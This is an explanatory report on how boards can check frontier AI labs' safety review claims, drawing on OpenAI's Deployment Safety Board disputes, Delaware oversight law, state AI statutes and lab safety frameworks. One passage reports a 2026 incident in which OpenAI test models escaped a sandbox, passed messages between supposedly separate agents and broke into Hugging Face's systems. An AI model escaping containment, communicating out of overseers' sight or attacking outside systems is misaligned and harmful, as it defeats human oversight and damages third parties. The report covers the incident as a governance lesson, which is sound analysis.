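# Records that let a board check an AI lab's safety review claims

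## Why a board needs more than an assurance that a review was passed

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of these labs have a safety framework, which is their own written policy on how they assess severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what must be true before they release a model. A safety review is the internal process that decides whether a particular model or feature can be released under that policy. Reviewers can approve the release, refuse it, or approve it on a condition. The board of directors is a small group that appoints the chief executive and oversees the company without running it.

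Directors rarely sit in on safety reviews and usually hear the result from management, often only that the model passed. To check that claim, they need a documentation trail, meaning all the linked records that let an outsider reconstruct a review and its outcome. The best-known case of a director asking for such records comes from OpenAI.

### Three features, one approval

OpenAI's board met in December 2022, while the company was preparing GPT-4, which it released the following March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly told the directors that a safety panel had approved several contested features. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for the documentation.

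Two pieces of journalism are the main sources for what Toner found. The first is a book excerpt by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, which the paper published in March 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that excerpt, Altman spoke of three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the same meeting in a *New Yorker* investigation, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) covered on 6 April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays Farrow's version, in which Toner requested the papers and found no approval for the most controversial features. The two versions are compatible, and if both are right, the one approved feature was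 not among those that most needed approval.

This account comes from reporting and allows more than one explanation. Altman may have known the statement was wrong, repeated what a subordinate told him, or mistaken a favourable discussion for a decision. In any of these cases, a director deciding whether the features were ready needed a signed decision record for each one, giving the panel's decision, any condition, the date and the evidence. With these records in the board papers, Toner could have seen in a minute or two that approval was missing or refused for two of the three features.

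### The Bing test in India

The panel in these stories was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. It reviewed models before release, and it also appears under other names, including "joint safety committee" and "joint safety board". OpenAI had not yet published a safety framework; its first appeared in December 2023.

Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India through its search engine, Bing, before the DSB had reviewed the model. Farrow and Marantz, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, write that another director, Tasha McCauley, found out when an employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had by then spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told their magazine: "It just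 was kind of completely ignored." TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

The accounts differ on which model was involved and who was responsible. Farrow and Marantz call it an early version of ChatGPT, while Hagey's summarisers call it GPT-4. Mowshowitz, a blogger who believes that Altman deserved to lose the job, wrote in an earlier post, *OpenAI #12*, that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* makes only the narrower charge that Altman failed to report it. That is a different failing, and it has better support.

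Toner's method would not have worked here. Nobody had told the board that the India test had passed a review, so directors had no claim to question, and they could not ask for the file on a launch they had never heard of. The reviewers' archive would not have helped either, because an approval that never took place leaves no record there. A more useful record would have been a list of deployments, kept by the people who deploy the models, giving each one's model version, place, start date and DSB decision number. A missing decision number would have shown immediately that the India test lacked approval. The list would have had to include launches by partners, since Microsoft ran this one.

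### The legal exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

Some accounts merge the India test with a later episode, which involved a different model, a different launch and a false statement to an executive.

On 6 May 2026, jurors in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer until 2024. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the DSB anyway, according to AI Directory, a site that summarises AI news.

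Reports of her testimony mostly refer to "a new AI model". The name GPT-4 Turbo comes from the deposition of another witness, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a director in 2023, who testified under oath on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questions him about a memo he wrote for the independent directors before they dismissed Altman. Her questions about a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" concern GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI announced that model in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4. The India test involved an early GPT-4 inside a Microsoft product, before GPT-4's public release.

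Murati swore that GPT-4 Turbo did eventually go through the DSB. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended while questioning an expert witness that Altman had released the model without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Mowshowitz, working from Hagey's excerpt, also writes of a "decision not to go through the safety board", which he thinks was defensible. Sutskever, asked the same question under oath, replied, "I don't know." Murati's answer deserves the most weight because she is the only one of them who claims to have handled the matter herself. Still, more than two years after the release of a major commercial product, people could argue in court about whether it had gone through the DSB, a question that a dated DSB decision would settle.

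An exemption record would have answered Murati's question. This is a signed entry stating that a review was not required, naming the person who decided this and the rule that allowed it. Murati could have checked it for Kwon's signature. Without such a record she had to ask him, which worked because she was senior enough to ask and suspicious enough to do it. The public still has only her account of what Kwon told her and Hagey's report that Kwon denied giving such advice. Altman might have misunderstood or overstated a conversation with Kwon, and a written exemption would have ruled out both possibilities.

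The directors were further from the facts than Murati was. Sutskever testified that every screenshot in that section of the memo came from her and that he never spoke to Kwon. He thought at the time that he knew what had happened, but he told Eddy he later realised that he had known it only "through secondhand knowledge", which he now regards as "an invitation for further investigation". He had sent the 52-page memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. So the board weighed the dismissal of its chief executive partly on one officer's screenshots, passed on by another. The missing records also hurt Altman, because if the accusation was unfair, he had no signed exemption to answer it with.

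### The replies and the verdict

OpenAI's lawyers used that weakness. Under questioning from Eddy, Sutskever said he had not checked the memo's claims with several of the people it named, and that he thought the process leading to the dismissal was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", which supports the view that this was a quarrel about leadership more than a safety scandal.

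Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. His published answers are mostly about his general conduct, and often about what he remembers. He told Farrow and Marantz that he did not remember several of the exchanges they asked him about. One was a call in which directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and he reportedly replied, "I can't change my personality." People do forget conversations, which is a good reason not to base a release decision on one.

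Fortune (2024) reported that Toner, in a May 2024 podcast interview, accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after Altman's return, gave the company's formal reply. He said that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the events of November 2023 and concluded that the earlier board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. Even if correct, this finding about the directors' motives does not establish whether the panel approved one feature or three.

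The review itself is hard to check. OpenAI released no written report of it, and the new directors received oral briefings. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that everyone who joined the board after his reinstatement had been briefed, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Two directors, Taylor and Larry Summers, were in charge of the review. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said under oath that he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

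Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May, in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, that Musk had lost his suit. The case was about OpenAI's turn from its nonprofit origins, and the jurors did not have to decide what the DSB had approved, so their verdict neither confirms nor refutes any of the three accounts.

### Why directors know less than executives

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board's role is to oversee the people who manage an organisation. Directors meet a few times a year, and most have other jobs. Executives write the agenda, choose the slides and decide which problems are worth the board's time. They are also responsible for meeting the launch date and the partner's expectations, so whoever tells the board that a review went well often has the most reason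 to want that result.

OpenAI's board had a severe form of the problem. Toner told the court that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and the Daily Journal quotes her as being "used to the board not being ... informed about things". McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a commercial company, depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Even Sutskever, who was chief scientist as well as a director, could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had been before the DSB.

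A board that doubts its chief executive's honesty needs evidence that others will believe before it can act. The directors of 2023 dismissed Altman, failed to persuade the staff, and reversed themselves within days. More paperwork does not cure dishonesty, and one could argue that such a board should find another chief executive. Schizer came close to this view, saying that on the facts Molo asked him to assume, a board could not accept the conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Records also matter when nobody lies, because an honest executive can pass on a subordinate's mistake. The law lets directors rely on management to a considerable degree, within duties that vary from place to place, and in most companies directors could not function otherwise. But it is reasonable for them to ask for more when a release decision carries severe risks.

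A better objection is that records can be wrong too. Farrow and Marantz report that Holden Karnofsky, an earlier OpenAI director, voted against the company's new corporate structure, according to notes made at the time. They also report that the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI disputes this. It says that several employees remember an abstention, and it produced the minutes. But the company wrote those minutes, and their accuracy is in dispute. An outsider can learn more by comparing them with notes held by someone else.

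Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. The sponsor of a clinical trial, meaning the company or institution responsible for it, has an interest in reporting that the trial followed the rules. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether the drug may be sold, and it does not have to take the sponsor's word. It can send an inspector to the sponsor and the hospitals to compare the reported results with the original patient records. The sponsor must also keep a trial master file, a collection of records from which an inspector can reconstruct what was done. A lab's board likewise has to make a serious decision based on the word of people who want a particular answer, but it is in a weaker position than the regulator. The board is part of the company, whereas the regulator is independent and can keep a drug off the market. No US agency has to approve a frontier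 model before release. Sponsors follow rules written by others, but a lab writes its own safety framework and can set a standard that is easy to pass. A tested drug also stays the same molecule, while engineers can change a model within days or hand it to a partner. The tests for AI models are less mature, too. Toner, in her deposition, called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry". According to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the court trial for *The Verge*, the most Toner would say in favor of the DSB's methods was that they became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

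## What company law and AI laws require to be recorded

Company law requires directors to oversee management, but it is much vaguer than drug regulation about what anyone must record. The most influential American rules come from Delaware, where OpenAI and many other large companies are incorporated. Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case in the state's Court of Chancery. They must make a good faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and then they must monitor what it reports.

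The duty does not specify which records to keep. Records matter because judges have to work out, often years later, what a board knew and how it responded, and minutes and slides are usually the best evidence.

### Blue Bell's minutes

Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. It recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A stockholder sued the directors for breaching their duty of loyalty. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand*.

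A memo from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019), reports that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no procedure for management to raise concerns with it. Managers had seen warning signs before the outbreak but didn't pass them on, and they gave the directors a one-sided picture. The company made only ice cream, yet the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court held that one can infer bad faith when a board "has undertaken no efforts to make sure it is informed" about a compliance issue central to the business.

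Blue Bell's directors may have discussed listeria without anyone recording it. At this early stage of a case, however, the court draws reasonable inferences in favour of the person suing, so the lack of any mention in the minutes counted against the directors. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) concluded from the case that boards need to document both their deliberations and what they do in response. That is sensible advice for avoiding liability, but if the minutes record only that directors "discussed safety", a later reader cannot learn from them what the directors had heard or whether it was true.

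### What Clovis's directors saw

Clovis Oncology's board had the kind of oversight system that Blue Bell's lacked. One of its committees was responsible for overseeing compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, and the directors, many of whom had long experience in medicine or biotechnology, spent hours of their meetings on the company's most promising drug. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), the stockholders mainly complained that this system worked but the directors ignored the information they received through it. The judge, Vice Chancellor Slights, was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so he assumed the allegations were true.

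The drug was rociletinib, or Roci, a treatment for lung cancer. Clovis had nothing on the market and was racing AstraZeneca's rival drug, Tagrisso. Before such a trial, the sponsor and the FDA agree on a protocol for running it and measuring success. Clovis chose RECIST, a widely used standard whose key figure is the objective response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrink by a meaningful amount. The stockholders read RECIST as counting a patient only when a later scan confirms the shrinkage. Clovis also counted patients without that second scan, which made Roci look better, and told investors that its results followed RECIST.

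The stockholders said that the directors could have seen this from their own board papers. They set the response rates in those papers against the ones that Clovis gave to outsiders:

| Date | What the board saw | What Clovis told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | 58%, which management expected to improve with "second and third scans" | 58%, on investor calls and in a press release |
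| Around September 2014 | 63%, mixing confirmed and unconfirmed responses; another slide carried the note "*Unconfirmed" | A rate similar to Tagrisso's; in November, 67% |
| December 2014 | A forecast of less than 60% by mid-March, and possibly less than 50% | The earlier figures again, in the annual report of February 2015 |
| 29 April 2015 | At most 53.3% in any group of patients, and 37.1% in one of them | 59%, in a medical journal the next day |
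| October and November 2015 | 46%, with the label "(Unconf + Conf)" | 60%, on 5 November |

In July 2015 management received final data showing a response rate of 42%. A week later Clovis raised more than $316 million by selling shares. The prospectus, which every director signed, gave the rate as 60%. The FDA then insisted that Clovis count only confirmed responses. On 16 November Clovis announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28% to 34%, and its shares immediately fell 70%. It stopped seeking approval for Roci the following May.

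Slights doubted that anyone could prove this board had no reporting system, so the first half of the Caremark claim was weak. He let the second half proceed, writing that the slides "should have prompted questions—if not objections—from the Board". The law normally protects directors who rely on their officers. Slights refused to apply that protection at this stage because, if the allegations were right, the slides and the pressure to keep up with Tagrisso would have made it unreasonable to take management's word.

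The directors raised serious objections, arguing that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed responses for interim results and that its guidance was less clear than the stockholders claimed. Slights left those disputes for later. He also warned that the stockholders might struggle to prove that the board's failure caused the company's losses, since Roci may not have worked anyway. The opinion is therefore good evidence of what a claim needs to survive a motion to dismiss, but much weaker evidence that Clovis's directors did anything wrong.

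The documents came from Clovis, whose stockholders had used their legal right to inspect company records before suing and received about 3,000 pages. Clovis's directors wanted the judge to interpret other pages from that batch in their favour. He declined to treat those pages as settling the facts, because the company had chosen which documents to hand over and there might be others. A lab's board should be equally careful with a folder of approvals that management has assembled for a meeting.

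The trial also had more ordinary record-keeping faults. Managers counted 238 departures from the protocol in September 2015, and in October the FDA cited Clovis for failing to maintain patients' case histories and consent records. According to the complaint, the board received notice of several of these violations on 10 December, more than three weeks after the shares collapsed. The stockholders thought the board had probably heard more at its regular meetings.

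### How hard these claims are to win

Stockholders bring a Caremark claim on behalf of the company. Since the board normally decides whether the company sues, they must first show that the board could not decide fairly, for instance because most directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. They also need specific facts suggesting that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, since even gross negligence is not enough. Delaware judges have repeatedly called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

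Some claims still go forward. Boeing's stockholders sued after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, alleging that the board had failed to oversee the plane's safety. In *In re Boeing* (2021), the Court of Chancery decided that they had adequately alleged that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. JD Supra, which publishes commentary by law firms, reports that the allegations included a misplaced focus on rapid production, and that the case settled for $237.5 million. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true, but its size gives other boards reason to pay attention.

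The legal position of a lab's directors depends heavily on what is on the slides they are shown. Suppose management tells the board that features A, B and C of a new model all passed safety review, when in fact the reviewers approved A, approved B on a condition that nobody met, and never received C. If the slide lists B as "approved, condition open" and the directors say nothing, they are in roughly the same position as Clovis's directors. If it lists all three as "passed", they have seen no warning to ignore. A board with a safety committee and regular reports would probably also satisfy the first half of the duty. Caremark therefore gives directors good reason to set up a reporting system and read its reports, but much less reason to check a summary that shows no problems, which was Toner's problem at OpenAI. In the short run, a director who never asks for the review file may even be safer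 in court than one who asks, finds the gap and does nothing.

### What a director can ask to see

Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets any director inspect a company's "books and records" and its other corporate records, as long as the request is reasonably related to the director's role. Toner therefore did not need to allege bad faith to ask for documents. If the company refuses a request, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the director's purpose is improper.

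Stockholders have a narrower right, and the Delaware legislature narrowed it further on 25 March 2025. They must act in good faith, describe their purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and ask only for records specifically related to that purpose. "Books and records" now means a fixed list for them, which includes:

- the minutes of the board and its committees
- records of any action that the board or a committee took
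- materials that directors received in connection with those actions.

To obtain other specific records, a stockholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the records are necessary and essential.

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, despite its name, was an internal panel and not a committee of the board of directors. A stockholder could see such a panel's decisions fairly easily if they had been in the board papers for a vote, but would otherwise have to meet the higher standard. A director could ask for them directly.

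The 2025 amendment also gives companies an incentive to keep formal minutes. If a company has no board minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which might mean emails or messages. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) points out that companies with thorough board documentation can take advantage of the new limits. Part of the benefit to these companies is that stockholders see less of their other records.

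Directors' rights to inspect company records are broad, but they also have limits. Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) describes them as broader than stockholders' rights, and Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* calls them "almost unlimited" for records that directors need to do their job. The second article covers *Chammas v. NavLink*, a 2016 case in which the court explained that some communications are outside the right. The article advises directors to request only what they need, because a demand for "all communications" might include everyday exchanges about ordinary business. A director of our fictional lab would do better to request the signed decisions on features A, B and C, the evidence that B's condition was met, and the date C went to the reviewers.

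The company would have no records to produce for C. Section 220 lets a director examine the records a company has, but does not require it to create a decision record for each release. A director who receives no paper on C cannot tell from that alone whether the review never took place or somebody lost the file. Delaware's Section 224 also lets a company keep records on any storage device or network, provided it can turn them into legible paper within a reasonable time. It does not require the company to log who changed a record or to keep the earlier version.

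### OpenAI's two boards

Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing were ordinary companies with stockholders. OpenAI is a nonprofit that controls a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Under *Marchand*, oversight is part of a director's duty of loyalty. Nonprofit directors owe that duty too, so the same reasoning should apply to them. Enforcement differs because a nonprofit has no stockholders to sue on its behalf. A PBC does have stockholders, but state attorneys general do much of the work of holding a charity to its purpose.

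The attorneys general of California and Delaware used that position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised in return for the state not objecting. The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its mission and to the public as its beneficiaries. The PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests.

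The agreement gives most of the power over releases to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety processes for developing and deploying models, and a contract with the PBC gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions in this area. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within the risk thresholds for release. OpenAI must tell California in advance about any material change to this authority.

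The provisions on information are weaker. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. Kolter may attend all meetings of the PBC board and its committees, and must receive whatever that board regularly receives, along with any additional safety and security information it is given. These provisions entitle Kolter to the same information as the PBC's directors, but no more. If management tells the directors only that A, B and C passed, it need not tell Kolter anything further.

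An observer also lacks a director's right under section 220 to demand the PBC's other records. The committee's other members have that right because they sit on both boards. The PBC must also provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A determined committee could use this to have its own people examine the review files. But none of the agreement's 28 paragraphs requires OpenAI to keep a record of each release decision or to send the committee the evidence behind it.

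The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the state negotiated its own terms, including that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, one of them the committee's chair, would not serve on the PBC board, and that the state would receive advance notice of significant governance changes. OpenAI had not named the second of these directors by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

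Not For Private Gain does report evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that at other times its requests for more data before a final review had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better than anything publicly known about the 2022 board, although OpenAI has not published which models were involved or why. The group also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own to help it oversee the PBC.

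An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 shows why that could matter. Its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but had not understood the significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its tests and advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

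The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, OpenAI had the same weakness as Blue Bell, where the board did not see the warning signs that managers saw. In that case, Kolter's right to see the PBC board's papers would have been of little use. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. A dated list of what the committee received would show whether it had a chance to act before the attack.

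### When a lab's own policy becomes a legal duty

In *Clovis*, Slights noted that Delaware courts are more willing to hold directors responsible for failing to monitor compliance with the law than for failing to prevent harm from ordinary business risks. This can make Caremark harder to apply to a safety framework that an AI lab wrote for itself, because the framework resembles business policy. Clovis had also chosen its own standard, RECIST, when it could have picked another, and the choice became serious because the FDA held the company to it. Laws that penalise a lab for breaking its own framework could have a similar effect.

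California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest American example. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to comply with SB 53 and with the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they meet the Act's requirements. The group Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it does not follow this framework, but complains that the framework is weaker than the company's older one and largely limited to models deployed externally. A board therefore needs to know which framework a model "passed" under, because violating the older one may break a promise but not the law.

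Two more state laws take effect in January 2027. The table lists the main duties they impose, as described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Law | In force | What large developers must do | Enforcement or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Penalties, including for not following the framework |
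| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties to those in California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

Directors can check a claim against a published framework, because it commits the lab to particular steps before a release. An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. The board of our fictional lab would not learn from either document that B's condition was still open on launch day. The Illinois audits may do more to encourage record-keeping, since an auditor would find it hard to confirm that a lab had followed its framework without seeing records of individual decisions.

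## What frontier labs record now and what their boards see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, along with some test results when they release a model. An outsider can use these to work out roughly who assesses a model, who makes a recommendation and who decides. The records of individual decisions mostly stay inside the company.

Outsiders have trouble judging how good labs' safety review records are. When a document isn't public, they can't tell whether the lab keeps it privately or never wrote it. The best clue is usually a public commitment to make the record, although a lab can break such a commitment.

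### OpenAI's path to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy, was last updated on 15 April 2025. It deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May 2026, to comply with Californian and European rules. This newer framework also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

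The *Preparedness Framework* sets out the main steps:

1. Staff run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can ask for deeper testing first.
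3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
4. The SAG recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes conditions or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
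6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports. The board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. The committee gets "visibility into processes", but the framework doesn't require management to send it both reports before each release, so its members, like Toner in 2022, may have to know what to ask for.

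Under the newer framework, OpenAI also writes a justification before deploying a model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could make the justification invalid. This would help with feature B in our fictional release. If B is acceptable only while a certain filter is running, the justification should mention the filter, and a director could ask whether it is on. But the framework does not specify who signs the justification or whether the committee receives it.

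Feature C, which nobody submitted for review, is harder to catch. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to a new feature only if the feature is significant enough that the existing reports no longer reasonably cover the model. The SAG decides ambiguous cases that are brought to it, and its promise to record decisions presumably covers these. But if the product team considers C a minor change, the SAG may never hear of it, and OpenAI has made no public promise to record the team's reasons. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo arose from a similar gap.

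The SAG also has limited independence. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can also act without the SAG's participation. This makes sense, because an advisory group that could delay indefinitely would in effect have a veto. But if leadership does so, there might be no SAG recommendation to document, and a board would particularly want to know why.

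For models with high capabilities, the security rules in OpenAI's framework require staff to authorise, document, test and approve every change to the company's systems before deploying it, and to keep "comprehensive records of changes". The framework has no equally detailed rule for the decision to release a model.

After the decision, OpenAI reports its assessment results in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details in a system card, a safety document that accompanies a new model. For models under EU law, it updates the report if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. One exception is when it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which could apply often at a company that releases models frequently.

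### How OpenAI judged Astra

Test scores alone do not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its tests in advance, but both frameworks also rely on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Using judgment is reasonable because a test can be badly designed, and users may later find ways to get more out of a model than the testers did. It can also make the company more cautious. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the written reasons are important because someone with every test score still could not work out the decision or show that it was wrong.

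OpenAI's Astra model shows how much of this becomes public. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI dated 7 August, said the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. By 1 September the company had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. Outsiders can date both findings and see how the company's view changed.

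The decisions between those dates are harder to follow. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for its latest models intended for deployment. Many tasks involving Astra remained on hold, while others continued under the company's strictest security rules. The post does not mention the SAG or the board's committee. A reader cannot tell from it who decided which work could continue, or when OpenAI considered the Critical standard settled.

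OpenAI now wants some of this paperwork to begin earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases, structured arguments about risk backed by evidence, as a goal to work towards. An earlier start makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, because those models were still in testing and documentation started at release would have come too late.

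### Who has the last word at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive makes "all final decisions", which the board may reverse. The newer framework refers readers to the same rules. But OpenAI's agreement with California also gives the Safety and Security Committee the approval right. Both can hold if the chief executive decides and the committee can block the decision. In that case, a complete file needs an entry from both the chief executive and the committee.

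Outside accounts of the arrangement differ. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, the committee has the final say over new models, including Astra. The article is mainly about Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, in September 2026. While working at OpenAI, Christiano had helped invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback. On joining, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. His arrival gives the committee another member who can question technical evidence, but it does not in itself change which papers the committee receives.

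The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee these risks for EU purposes. They and the Safety and Security Committee receive material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The framework does not specify what the OpenAI Ireland directors see about an individual release.

The other body is the Deployment Safety Board shared with Microsoft, which was at the centre of the 2022 dispute. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a response to an international questionnaire, says this panel reviews launches "in certain circumstances". OpenAI published its current *Preparedness Framework* on the same day, but neither that framework nor the newer framework mentions the panel. Anyone who listed expected approvals from the frameworks alone would therefore miss it, and could not tell from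 them whether it still operates.

In the questionnaire, OpenAI also describes in some detail its investigation logs, its reviews of root causes and a register in which each identified risk has an owner who tracks it until it is resolved. It keeps incident records and examines them in internal audits. These practices are useful, but they start only after somebody has noticed a risk or an incident, so Feature C might never enter the register or the incident records.

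It has also become less clear who assembles the evidence. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks. That can work well, but somebody still has to make sure the file for each release is complete.

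### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, set out a process much like OpenAI's, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own pair of reports parallels Anthropic's. Staff wrote a Capability Report, and the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy. If they chose to, they first had to send their decision and the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint some of its directors. This arrangement was well suited to checking a claim because directors received the evidence without having to request it.

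Version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, introduced in 2026, gives a central place to Risk Reports, which cover several models at once. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that these reports go further than system cards by assessing the overall risk and giving the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. When those reasons depend partly on how little a model adds to the risk that already exists in the industry, both the board and the Trust must approve.

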